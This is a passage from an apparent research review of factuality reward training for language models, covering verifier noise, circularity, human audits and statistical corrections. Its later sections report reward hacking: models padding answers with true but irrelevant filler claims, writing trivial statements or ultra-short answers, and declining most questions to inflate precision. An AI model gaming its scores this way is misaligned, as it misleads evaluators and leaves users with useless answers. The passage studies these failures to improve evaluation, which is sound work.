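It isn't clear which of the two evidence sources is new. The FactAlign paper reports SAFE scores with ColBERT, a retriever that usually searches a local document collection, so Wikipedia may have been the original source. If so, web search is the more independent test. The gain was slightly smaller there, but the difference of less than half a point is well within the uncertainty, as the 95% interval for the web result runs from 1.28 to 4.15. The gain is modest and doesn't depend on one collection of documents, but it could still depend on how SAFE extracts and judges claims in both tests.

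### Separating noise from circularity

Scores can change considerably even when the model stays the same. The next table lists the changes that Amatya and colleagues measured, with the untrained model in the last three rows.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Size of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| the scoring session | one model and 64 prompts | 1.5 points of F1@100 |
| the training run | FactGRPO's data and number of steps | 1.8 points of precision on biographies |
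| the test prompts, newly generated in 2026 | the model's weights | about 19 points of F1@100 |
| $K$, from 5 to 29 | the answers and verdicts | 11 points of F1@K on biographies |
| the evidence, from web search to Wikipedia | the answers, claims and judge | 21 points of precision on biographies |
| the judge, from GPT-4o to gpt-oss-120b | the answers on TruthfulQA | 5 points of accuracy |

The second row exists because the first FactGRPO run accidentally omitted the relevance term from the reward, so Amatya and colleagues ran the training again. That term contributed only about a tenth of the average reward, so the two runs are nearly repeats. Their difference gives a rough idea of how much the result might vary between runs, though a single pair can't measure that variation properly.

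Some of these shifts are random noise from a new scoring session. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it produced identical claim lists for fewer than half of them. Such noise can make a gain look too large or too small, and averaging over more prompts reduces it. Other shifts come from new prompts, a different $K$ or different evidence, which move the scores of all models, usually in the same direction. These shifts matter most when someone compares a new score with an older published one. With the 2026 prompts, that comparison could create or hide a difference of 19 points, almost as large as FactGRPO's published average gain of 23.

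Circular inflation favours the trained model in particular. Neither adding prompts nor comparing the models under identical conditions will remove it as long as the verifier is the same. When a different verifier rescores the models, the relevant result is therefore whether the gap between the trained and untrained models changes, since a large shift in absolute scores is not evidence of circularity.

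On TruthfulQA, where the judge compares answers with references, replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b changed up to a third of the labels. The new judge was more lenient, raising the untrained model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6% and FactGRPO's from 23.1% to 29.4%. The gap between them narrowed only from 18.5 to 17.2 points, so FactGRPO's lower accuracy does not depend on one judge being lenient or strict.

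Paired scoring reduces ordinary noise. The evaluator scores both models on the same prompts in the same session and calculates the difference for each prompt. Scoring the two models separately first showed a gain of 2.72 points for FactAlign's checkpoint. That gain was hard to trust because the 95% interval for the difference between two scorings of the same model ran from −2.05 to 5.04. Paired scoring showed almost the same gain, 2.68 points, but its interval excluded zero.

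### Retraining with a VeriScore reward elsewhere

Two other papers trained models on a VeriScore reward as a baseline for their own methods. The reward they describe is the one Chen and colleagues introduced with FactGRPO, so their results further test whether its gain reappears. The table compares precision on biographies in these two papers with the original result. The original training and the retraining by Amatya and colleagues also included fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

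| Trained by | Model | Scored with | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (original) | Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore, web search | 25.9% | 47.1% |
| Amatya and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore, web search | 35.1% | 34.2% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 models, documents about the subject | 23.8% | 48.3% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-4.1 models, documents about the subject | 18.1% | 38.9% |
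| *Only Say What You Know* | Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore with GPT-5, web search | 41.4% | 44.2% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-8B | VeriScore with GPT-5, web search | 30.7% | 29.7% |
| *Only Say What You Know* | Qwen3-4B | VeriScore with GPT-5, web search | 26.3% | 23.1% |

The study by Chen, Asai and colleagues, who developed Binary RAR, also found a large gain. During training, Qwen3-32B extracted the claims and checked them against stored web pages. The evaluation used the same GPT-4.1 models as for Binary RAR, with passages about the person in the prompt. On WildHallucination, a set of questions about real people, places and other subjects, precision rose by about 18 points for both models, even though the judge and the documents differed from those used in training.

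The two verifiers still used the same written instructions for extracting and verifying claims. A policy could have learned to write claims that get too much credit under those instructions, and a different model following them might make the same mistakes.

Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole gain, however. Suppose that both verifiers accepted 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones in the untrained Qwen3-8B's biographies. If the model had not improved, the evaluation verifier's false-accept rate would have to rise to about 40% to produce a measured precision of 48.3%. If the two verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the figure Kohli found between language models, the training verifier's false-accept rate would have to reach about 86%. The starting rates are assumptions, but the calculation suggests that much of the gain is real, meaning that the trained model's claims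 match the evidence more often.

The same training also lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, from 54.7 to 42.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute this to vaguer answers and true but irrelevant statements, which a claim verifier wouldn't penalise.

In *Only Say What You Know*, the VeriScore reward hardly changed precision. Averaged over five benchmarks, Qwen3-8B went from 60.2% to 60.3% and Llama-3.1-8B from 62.9% to 63.0%. Of the five models tested, Qwen3-14B improved the most, by 2.2 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost 2.0 points.

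Llama-3.1-8B's higher F1 score came almost entirely from recall, which rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. The model made more supported claims, but about the same share of its claims lacked support. Recall and precision diverged most on Factory, where recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% and precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The baseline's reward includes a bonus for supported claims, which was set to zero for FactGRPO's main model. If the bonus had a nonzero weight here, it could explain why the model wrote more without becoming more precise, but the description of the baseline doesn't give that weight.

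For Qwen3-8B, training on a VeriScore reward added almost 25 points on biographies when they were scored with other models and documents, but nothing when they were scored with VeriScore. Circularity can't easily explain this, because overlap between the reward and the scorer should have produced the reverse pattern. *Only Say What You Know* doesn't name the judge used in training, so the exact overlap is unknown, but the pipeline is nominally the same.

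Differences in training are a more plausible cause. Binary RAR raised Qwen3-8B's precision on biographies from 23.8% to 54.2% in its own paper, but it too failed to improve precision in *Only Say What You Know*, where the figure went from 30.7% to 29.6%. Both rewards may have worked poorly there because of the training prompts, settings or length of training. Researchers also have less reason to tune a baseline than their own method.

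Retraining changes the model as well as the score, so it can't isolate the effect of a new verifier. A cleaner test is to rescore the answers of both the original trained model and its base model. Amatya and colleagues did this for FactAlign's checkpoint with new evidence. None of these three papers did it for the original FactGRPO model, so its published gain in factual precision is still supported only by VeriScore.

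## Checking the gain with human fact-checkers

Human fact-checkers can test a gain without relying on a claim verifier's verdicts. They are slow and expensive, so such evidence is scarce, but FactTune provides some. Tian and colleagues had people rate answers from the trained model and from a version with only ordinary fine-tuning, and compared these ratings with scores from FActScore, which they had used to rank the training pairs.

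### What people found in FactTune's answers

The raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and earned about $16 to $18 an hour. Each received a prompt, an answer and the title of a Wikipedia article to check the answer against. They counted the facts in the answer and how many were incorrect, which gave its accuracy.

| Questions | Scored by | Ordinary fine-tuning | FactTune | Gain in points |
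|---|---|---|---|---|
| biographies | people | 58.2% | 84.6% | 26.4 |
| biographies | FActScore | 66.9% | 92.1% | 25.2 |
| medical | people | 66.2% | 83.8% | 17.6 |
| medical | FActScore | 53.4% | 80.6% | 27.2 |

Human fact-checkers found a large improvement on both biographies and medical questions. The gain they measured on biographies was about the same as FActScore's, but on medical questions it was almost ten points smaller. Tian and colleagues conclude that the improvements don't come from exploiting the evaluation. That seems right for most of the gain, although the comparison is rougher than it looks in the table.

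The human raters and FActScore used different denominators. FActScore divides by the number of claims a language model extracts, while the raters decided for themselves what counted as a fact. If the language model extracts 20 claims from an answer and four are false, the answer's precision is 80%. A rater who merges the 16 true claims into eight facts but lists each error separately gets 8/12, or 67%. Training the model may also have changed how the raters counted. In the first version of their paper, Tian and colleagues observe that the trained model writes simpler and more direct sentences, which probably leave less room for merging. Some of the gain the raters measured could come from this change in style.

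The sample was also small. The version published in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports the same human results and adds that they cover 25 answers per model. Without the individual ratings, we can only calculate the worst case, in which every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The 95% interval for each gain would then extend about 24 points either side of it. The interval for the biography gain would still exclude zero, but the interval for the medical gain would not. Real answers mix true and false claims, so the actual intervals should be much narrower.

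These 25 answers don't seem typical of the full test sets. The next table compares their FActScore results for Llama-1 with the main Llama-1 results in the two versions of the paper.

| Answers scored by FActScore | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| human-checked sample | 66.9% to 92.1% | 53.4% to 80.6% |
| main results, first version | 56.8% to 81.2% | 63.0% to 70.7% |
| main results, ICLR version | 69.6% to 81.2% | 60.0% to 74.6% |

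The ICLR version uses larger test sets: 125 people instead of 59, and 100 medical conditions instead of 50. Its biography gain is 11.6 points, less than half the first version's 24.4, mainly because the model with ordinary fine-tuning scored higher. In the human-checked sample, the gain measured by FActScore was 25 points on biographies and 27 on medical questions, far above the ICLR results. Neither version explains the difference. The human study is good evidence that FactTune made the model more accurate, but its 26-point gain is a poor estimate of the average improvement.

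Like FActScore, the raters checked the answers against Wikipedia. They could read the whole article, including tables, so they could catch errors that FActScore missed because it retrieved the wrong passages, but not errors that Wikipedia itself contains. Tian and colleagues do not report how well the raters agreed with each other or whether they knew which model had written an answer.

### Equal gains can hide a higher false-accept rate

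FActScore seems to have accepted a larger share of false claims after training, although the biography results at first appear to show that its errors stayed the same. This calculation assumes that the human fact-checkers were right and that both methods counted the same claims. Before training, 58 of every 100 claims were true and FActScore accepted 67. Even if it accepted all the true claims, it must also have accepted nine of the 42 false ones, a false-accept rate of 21%. After training, 85 claims were true and it accepted 92. On the same assumption, it accepted seven or eight of the 15 false ones, a rate of 49%.

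But the number of accepted falsehoods hardly changed. It fell from about nine to between seven and eight per 100 claims, or stayed near 12 if FActScore accepted only 95% of true claims both times. This suggests that the policy mostly dropped the falsehoods that the verifier rejects and did not learn to write new ones that pass.

One of the printed examples contains a falsehood that could go undetected in this process. The trained model's biography of Greta Gerwig states that she received an Oscar nomination for Best Actress for *Lady Bird*, but she was nominated for directing and writing the film. A judge that sees a passage about her Oscar nominations could easily accept the claim.

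The medical results suggest a different change. FActScore gave both models lower scores than people did, so it must have rejected some true claims. If its false-accept rate was 20% throughout, its true-accept rate must have risen from about 70% to 92%. If its true-accept rate stayed constant, its false-accept rate would have had to rise from at most 7% to at least 80%, which is hard to believe. The extra ten points probably come from true claims that became easier to confirm, or from the way people counted.

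Both calculations rely on small samples and assume a common denominator. Tian and colleagues could have avoided that assumption by having the raters label the claims that FActScore extracted. At the average length in the first version, 25 biographies from the trained model contain about 460 claims. If 15% were false, the raters would have had about 70 false claims to label, enough for a rough estimate of the false-accept rate.

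### The GPT-4 cross-check

Tian and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to count the factual errors in each answer. They compared its average counts with FActScore's for three models on both kinds of question. The third model was FactTune-MC, a variant that ranks its training pairs by a language model's confidence in each claim rather than FActScore's verdicts.

The two sets of averages were highly correlated across the six combinations, and GPT-4 also found far fewer errors in FactTune's answers than in those of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. These results support the claim that FactTune reduces errors, but they give little evidence of how much. If FActScore counted 10, 6 and 2 errors for three models and GPT-4 counted 10, 8 and 6, the correlation would be perfect even though the reduction measured by FActScore would be twice as large. Error counts also fall when answers become shorter, even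 if the share of false claims stays the same.

FActScore is closer to a held-out verifier for FactTune-MC than for FactTune. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims in both training and evaluation, but FActScore's verdicts had no role in training FactTune-MC. In the ICLR version, FactTune-MC scored 81.9% on biographies, slightly more than FactTune's 81.2%, so a gain of that size evidently doesn't require training on FActScore. FactTune-MC achieved it partly by including fewer claims, with 9.7 correct facts per biography compared with 13.5 before training and 14.5 for FactTune.

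### How people first validated FActScore

The evidence that FActScore agrees with human fact-checkers comes from a more careful study than the one by Tian and colleagues, but it covers only systems not trained against FActScore.

Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI write biographies of 183 people, chosen evenly from 20 categories. The categories were defined by region and by how often the person appears in Wikipedia or how many views their page gets. One group of annotators corrected a language model's list of claims, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%. A second group of freelancers with fact-checking experience then labeled each claim using Wikipedia. They had all passed a two-hour qualification test.

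Two freelancers labeled each answer in a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to debatable claims, such as the claim that Gerhard Fischer is an inventor. His Wikipedia article has "inventor" in its title, but according to the text, someone else had invented the metal detector decades earlier. Most of the other disagreements were plain mistakes.

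An automatic score can closely match the human score even when many individual verdicts are wrong. The automatic version that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT had an F1 of only 70.5 out of 100 for identifying unsupported claims. Its false accepts and false rejects roughly cancelled out. Training against such a verifier is likely to upset that balance.

The human labels had limits too. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that the annotators had marked unsupported, and found support for three. One concerned a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. Like the verifier, an annotator who can consult only one source will reject some true claims because the source omits them.

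### A human audit of retrained models

There is much less human evidence on online reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues skipped human validation of FactGRPO because of its cost. The closest substitute is an audit by Amatya and colleagues, which includes answers from a model they trained themselves in a shorter FactGRPO run.

The audit covers 300 claims, 50 from the untrained model and 50 from each of the five retrained models. VeriScore had accepted half of the claims in each group. Two members of the research team labeled the claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Their only evidence was up to ten web search results per claim and, for biographies, passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Both judged that 24 of the items were not claims.

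The annotators judged claims by the web results and agreed with each other on 78% of the claims that both had labeled. On the 203 claims where they agreed, they sided with VeriScore on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the precision VeriScore reports is, if anything, too low.

These percentages are not the true-accept and false-accept rates, because they start from the verdict instead of the truth. Converting them requires the share of claims that VeriScore accepts, which is about 35% for the untrained model's biographies:

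| Of 100 claims | Supported according to people | Unsupported according to people |
|---|---|---|
| 35 that VeriScore accepts | 34 | 1 |
| 65 that VeriScore rejects | 23 | 42 |

On these figures, precision would be 57% instead of 35%, and the verifier would have a true-accept rate of 0.60 and a false-accept rate of 0.02. A verifier this strict would measure a true gain of ten points as fewer than six. This could have hidden a modest improvement in the retrained models, but a gain of 20 points would still have appeared as about 11. The conversion is rough because the audit's percentages combine biographies with other answers and exclude the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

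The 97% suggests only that VeriScore's judge rarely marks a claim as supported when the search results don't support it. If a search result repeated a false claim, the annotators had to mark that claim as supported, just as the judge would.

The audit can't show whether training changed the verifier's errors. Amatya and colleagues report the confirmation rates only for all six models together, and splitting them would leave very little data. The annotators agreed on about 34 claims per model, and VeriScore had accepted perhaps 17 of those. If 3% of these acceptances were wrong, we would expect about half an error per model, compared with two or three if training had raised the share to 15%. A difference of two errors could easily be chance. The FactGRPO model in the audit had also barely been trained.

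### Labeling claims from both models

A better check would label enough claims from both the trained and the untrained model to compare the verifier's error rates. One workable procedure is:

1. Choose a random set of evaluation prompts and collect both models' answers to each of them.
2. Extract claims from all the answers with the same extractor, then choose a random sample of claims from each answer.
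3. Remove reasoning text and layout tags, mix the two models' claims, and hide both the model's name and the verifier's verdict.
4. Show the annotators the prompt, the claim and the surrounding sentences, and let them search any source they consider reliable.
5. Have them label each claim true, false or unresolved, with a second annotator for at least part of the sample and a third person to settle disagreements.
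6. Calculate the true-accept and false-accept rates separately for each model, along with the number of accepted falsehoods per answer.

Annotators need to be free to search for their own evidence if the training and evaluation verifiers share an evidence source. If they see only the verifier's passages, they can find the judge's mistakes but not falsehoods in the passages themselves. Seeing those passages first may also influence what they look for, so they should begin with their own search.

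Annotators can sometimes tell which model wrote an answer even when its name is hidden. The FactTune model's answers are terse, and FactGRPO's have a special layout. Showing annotators short extracted claims removes most of these clues, although the surrounding sentences bring some of them back. Annotators still need those sentences, because an extractor can turn a misleading sentence into harmless claims or miss a false claim. They should be able to flag both problems, and the evaluator should compare how often they occur in each model's answers.

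Unresolved claims need a fixed scoring rule, since they may be more common for one model than for the other. A simple test is to calculate the gain twice, counting these claims first as true and then as false. If the gain disappears in either case, the sample isn't enough to show whether the gain is real.

Some evaluators may prefer to sample equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, as Amatya and colleagues did. This guarantees enough of both, but to calculate the false-accept rate, evaluators must then weight the results by how common each verdict is among all of the model's claims, as in the table above.

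Human errors shrink the measured gain, just as a verifier's steady errors do. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, agreement of 78% means that each is wrong about 13% of the time. Labels from one such annotator would turn a true gain of ten points into a measured gain of about seven and a half. With agreement of 90%, the error rate would be about 5% and the measured gain about nine points. But annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult claims, so agreement can make them look more accurate than they are.

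### How many claims to label

The required number depends on the question. In the running example, the false-accept rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40 during training. For an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a conventional 5% significance test, the number of false claims needed from each model is about

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{f_0(1-f_0)+f_1(1-f_1)}{(f_1-f_0)^2}=7.84\times\frac{0.16+0.24}{0.04}\approx 78$$

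or roughly 80. Nobody knows in advance which claims are false, so the sample has to be larger. Half of the untrained model's claims are false, which means labeling about 160. For the trained model, where 40% are false, it takes about 200. The better the model, the more labels the check requires. If only 15% of its claims were false, it would take more than 500.

Claims from the same answer are not independent. If the model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography may be wrong for the same reason. With $m$ false claims per answer and a correlation of $\rho$ between the verifier's verdicts on them, the required number of false claims grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With five false claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the evaluator needs about 140 false claims instead of 80.

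Amatya and colleagues avoided this problem by taking at most one claim from any answer. That gives the most information per label, but each label takes more work because the annotator has to learn about a new subject every time. Taking a few claims from each of many answers is usually a sensible compromise.

### Correcting the full verifier score

A verifier can score every claim cheaply but makes mistakes, while people can label only a sample. *Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines the two. It starts with the verifier's score on all the claims and adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels in the sample:

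$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(H_j-V_j)$$

$N$ is the number of claims that the verifier scored, and $n$ is the number that people labeled. $V$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the claim, $H$ is 1 if people judge it true, and each is 0 otherwise. The estimate rises when the verifier rejected a true claim and falls when it accepted a false one.

With 300 labeled claims per model, the running example would on average look like this:

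| Model | Verifier's score | True claims rejected, of 300 | False claims accepted, of 300 | Correction | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 0.55 | 15 | 30 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| trained | 0.70 | 18 | 48 | −0.10 | 0.60 |

The corrected gain is 0.10 instead of 0.15. The 95% interval is plus or minus about 0.07, assuming that the labeled claims are independent and that the verifier has scored many more claims than people have labeled. The correction works for any kind of verifier error, as long as the sample is random and the human labels are right.

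Each model needs its own sample, because applying the untrained model's correction to both scores would give 0.50 and 0.65, leaving the gain at 0.15. For the same reason, an older validation study on other systems can't supply the correction for a newly trained policy.

The interval for the gain runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, so the improvement is probably real. The interval also includes the uncorrected gain of 0.15, so we can't prove from this sample that the verifier inflated it. An 80% chance of detecting the five points of inflation would require about 1,100 labeled claims per model. The rise in the false-accept rate is clearer, at 0.20 plus or minus 0.11. Accepted falsehoods rise by six per 100 claims, plus or minus about five, which is just enough to suggest that the policy is producing new ones.

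Combining the verifier's scores with the human labels saves about 110 labels. The 300 human labels alone would give an interval of about ±0.08, compared with ±0.07 for the combined method. Matching the combined method with human labels alone would take about 410. The saving is modest because the verifier is wrong on 15% of the untrained model's claims and 22% of the trained model's, and a more accurate verifier would save more labels.

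The formula also has to match the score it corrects. Many papers calculate precision for each answer and then average over answers, so short answers count as much as long ones. In that case, the evaluator should calculate the difference between human and verifier precision for each sampled answer and average those differences.

### What the labels cost

Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, or about $4 per biography. Tian and colleagues report about nine minutes per biography and a total of about $2,000 for 505 biographies. Each biography had 26 to 41 claims, so labeling one claim cost 10 to 15 cents.

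Those prices apply to checking a whole biography against Wikipedia. Searching the open web takes longer, and a second annotator nearly doubles the cost. The next table uses the $4 price to compare three ways of collecting 300 labels for each of two models. The intervals are for the corrected gain of 0.10, with a correlation of 0.1 between the verifier's errors on claims from the same answer.

| Sample for each model | Cost for both models | 95% interval, either way |
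|---|---|---|
| 30 claims from each of 10 answers | $80 | 0.13 |
| 5 claims from each of 60 answers | $480 | 0.08 |
| 1 claim from each of 300 answers | $2,400 | 0.07 |

The last two costs are probably too high, because they are based on checking the whole answer even though the annotator checks only part of it. The middle design, unlike the cheapest, can distinguish the gain from zero, and it is almost as precise as the most expensive.

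For FactGRPO, $1,000 would pay for the middle design with two annotators per claim at these rates. Chen and colleagues used 40 H100 GPUs for the reinforcement learning and another 32 to run the verifier, so the labels would probably have been a small part of the project's cost. Checking every answer on all six benchmarks would have been expensive, but a sample would have been enough to test a 23-point gain.

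## Apparent gains that any claim verifier would credit

Human labels can correct a verifier's mistakes, but some gains are misleading even when the verifier makes none. For example, a model might answer a request for a biography with 20 true statements about the person's home town. A perfect verifier would label all 20 supported, as would human fact-checkers, so factual precision would be 100%. The answer would still be useless, because precision measures whether claims are true, not whether they answer the question.

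Scoring an answer by the share of its claims that the evidence supports leaves a gap in the measure, even if the verifier accepts every true claim and rejects every false one. A second verifier from another developer, using different documents, has the same gap if it scores answers the same way.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, show how large the effect can be. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to write two kinds of worthless biography, one that stated the obvious and one that repeated a few easy facts in different words. They scored both kinds with three verifiers.

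| Verifier | Ordinary biographies | Obvious statements | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FActScore with another extraction prompt | 53.9% | 75.9% | 78.1% |
| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |

The worthless text scored far higher than ordinary biographies under all three verifiers. This included SAFE, which searches the web instead of Wikipedia, so changing the source of evidence did not help. All three used the same judge model, but a better judge should also accept the claim that a professional footballer plays football. Even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2% on FActScore after the same fine-tuning on obvious statements.

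Adding true but trivial claims also makes false ones count for less in the score. If $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims are supported, adding $n$ trivial truths changes its precision from $S/T$ to $(S+n)/(T+n)$. An answer with 10 supported claims out of 20 rises from 50% to 75% when it gains 20 trivial truths, though its ten unsupported claims remain. Jiang and colleagues made about half of the supported claims in some biographies false, then appended sentences from their fine-tuned models. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

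### Filler claims in FactGRPO

Jiang and colleagues trained their models to write this way on purpose, but a reward for factual precision can have the same effect by accident. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he is an immigration attorney. It offered to "provide more information on immigration law", then listed many correct facts about it. Amatya and colleagues call such statements *filler claims*, meaning claims that the evidence supports but that don't address the prompt.

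FactGRPO's reward is the sum of a precision term, $S/(T+1)$, a detail term, $\lambda\log(1+S)$, and a relevance term with weight $\mu$. Only the relevance term depends on the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights and averaged the results over their six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the untrained model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
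|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained model | | | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail alone gave the highest precision, 74.5, and the lowest win rate, 36.9%. The model trained this way made 15 more supported claims per answer than the untrained model and less than half as many unsupported ones. When Chen and colleagues read its answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Replacing the detail term with the relevance term lowered precision to 68.1 but raised the win rate to 54.4%.

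The 6.4-point difference in precision between those two models is only a rough guide to how much filler can add, because some of the difference may be chance. Chen and colleagues report no repeat runs. The detail term also had such a small weight that going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so it is surprising that the answers changed so much.

The incentive to change the subject is strongest when the model doesn't know the answer. Amatya and colleagues trained a model with FactGRPO but without the relevance term. The model said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez, then explained what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

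An attempt at the requested biography would probably earn much less. If the evidence supported 7 of its 20 claims, the precision term would be 7/21, or 0.33. Even if the judge preferred this answer, a weight of $\mu=0.1$ would raise its reward only to 0.43. An answer that admitted ignorance and made no claims would earn 0 from the precision term.

The relevance term can still help when the answers to a prompt have similar precision, because an extra 0.1 is then enough to change which answer training reinforces. That may be how the small bonus raised the average win rate above 50%. FactGRPO's win rate was only 47.1% on the hard part of Factory, where its precision rose the most, but 59.8% on biographies, which are also difficult for the model. Difficult questions therefore don't always lead to less helpful answers.

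### How much a relevance filter removes

Amatya and colleagues also measured filler directly. They had a language model judge whether each claim was relevant, and credited only claims that were both relevant and supported. For the models that answer at length, this lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

The untrained model's score fell too, so these drops don't measure how much filler training added. The comparison between the models matters more:

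| Prompts | Filter | Untrained model | FactGRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biographies | no | 35.1% | 34.2% | −0.9 |
| biographies | yes | 28.3% | 30.1% | +1.8 |
| Alpaca-Fact | no | 61.8% | 62.4% | +0.6 |
| Alpaca-Fact | yes | 49.1% | 47.1% | −2.0 |

The filter improved FactGRPO's relative position on biographies and worsened it on Alpaca-Fact, but none of these differences in precision was significant. At least one filler claim appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, and this figure reached about 46% among the other models that give long answers.

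Amatya and colleagues show that FactGRPO's reward increases with the number of filler claims. They conclude that FactGRPO exploits its reward by writing filler, but their results don't show that the model they tested learned to write more of it, since that model had received only a tenth of the original training. The ablation by Chen and colleagues is better evidence that longer training can increase filler.

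The filter removes too much. In the human audit, the annotators agreed with it on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed. Amatya and colleagues therefore treat the drops of 4 to 15 points as an upper bound. If 45% of the supported claims the filter removed were relevant, the drops would shrink to about 2 to 8 points. The true drops could be smaller still, because the annotators were told to choose "irrelevant" when unsure.

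### Short answers and refusals

A model can also raise its precision by making very few claims, as FAITH did when it reached the highest precision on biographies with only 0.4 supported claims per answer.

This result is weak evidence about how well FAITH does its intended task. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines that task as giving short answers to factual questions, and tests the method only on such questions. Amatya and colleagues included long answers because the paper presents FAITH as a general method for improving factuality.

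The brevity came from FAITH's first stage, which fine-tunes the model on short reference answers. That stage cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and the reinforcement learning that followed left it at three.

Because FAITH's answers contain so few claims, its score depends heavily on how the evaluator treats answers with none. FAITH scored 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact when those answers counted as zero, but 78.1% when Amatya and colleagues excluded them, well above the untrained model's 61.8%. The ratio of FAITH's two scores implies that only about 13% of its answers, or 32 out of 248, contained any claim.

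Refusals cause the same problem on short questions, even when the evaluator has gold answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) leaves declined questions out of its SimpleQA score, so a model that answers $A$ of $N$ questions and gets $C$ right has a precision of $C/A$. Declining a question it would have got wrong reduces $A$ and leaves $C$ unchanged, so the score rises. Some papers also report an F1 score, the harmonic mean of $C/A$ and $C/N$, which simplifies to $2C/(N+A)$.

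The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of answers. The first pair of rows comes from Amatya and colleagues' test of KnowRL's released checkpoint, the second from Ren and colleagues, and the third from the retrained models on the common benchmark.

| Questions | Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | before KnowRL | 9 | 440 | 51 | 2.00% | 1.9% |
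| 500 | KnowRL checkpoint | 2 | 33 | 465 | 5.71% | 0.7% |
| 300 | before KnowRL | 5 | 234 | 61 | 2.09% | 1.9% |
| 300 | after KnowRL | 5 | 173 | 122 | 2.81% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | untrained Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | FactGRPO, retrained | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 6.6% |

The checkpoint's precision nearly tripled to 5.71%, but its correct answers fell from nine to two. It declined 93% of the questions, up from 10%, and answered only 35. Two correct answers are too few to show that it had learned which questions it could answer. A model with 2% accuracy that answered 35 questions chosen at random would get at least two right about 15% of the time.

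In Ren and colleagues' test, the model gave five correct answers both before and after training, but precision and F1 rose because it declined 61 more questions after training. F1 can also rise when a model gives more wrong answers. The retrained FactGRPO model had a higher F1 than the untrained model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

KnowRL's reward favors declining to answer when the model is unlikely to be correct. The reward for the final answer is 2 if it is correct, 1 if the model declines and −1 if it is wrong. An attempt with a probability $p$ of being correct therefore receives $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ on average, which is less than the reward for declining whenever $p$ is below 2/3. At $p=0.02$ the average is −0.94. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for declining from 1 to −1, the model declined 20.3% of the questions and got 78.7% wrong, almost the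 same percentages as before training.

The incentive doesn't always produce mass refusal. Amatya and colleagues trained one model with the initial fine-tuning stage and settings described in the paper, and by the end it refused only 0.2% of the training questions. Their four runs that skipped that stage or used the settings from the released code ended with refusal rates of 97% to 100%.

Declining can be a real improvement. The released checkpoint gave 407 fewer wrong answers and seven fewer correct ones, a trade that many users would accept. But a model that declined every question would give no wrong answers. Precision alone can't show whether a model has learned to recognize what it knows or has just stopped answering, so researchers should report the shares of all questions that it answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined.

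### Repeated claims and fragments

Extraction can inflate the number of supported claims even when every sentence in the answer is relevant. In a FactAlign biography of Jessie Mae Brown Beavers, VeriScore twice extracted the claim that she was a community leader, once with "a" and once with the ungrammatical "an", and marked both as supported. In FactGRPO's biography of the singer Mindy Smith, it extracted song titles such as "One Moment More" as separate claims and marked them as supported, although a title alone can't be true or false.

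The example from Chen and colleagues that FactGRPO prints, an answer about Bellevue Hospital in New York, also repeats both the founding year and the street address. The answer could get credit for each fact twice if the extractor misses the repetition.

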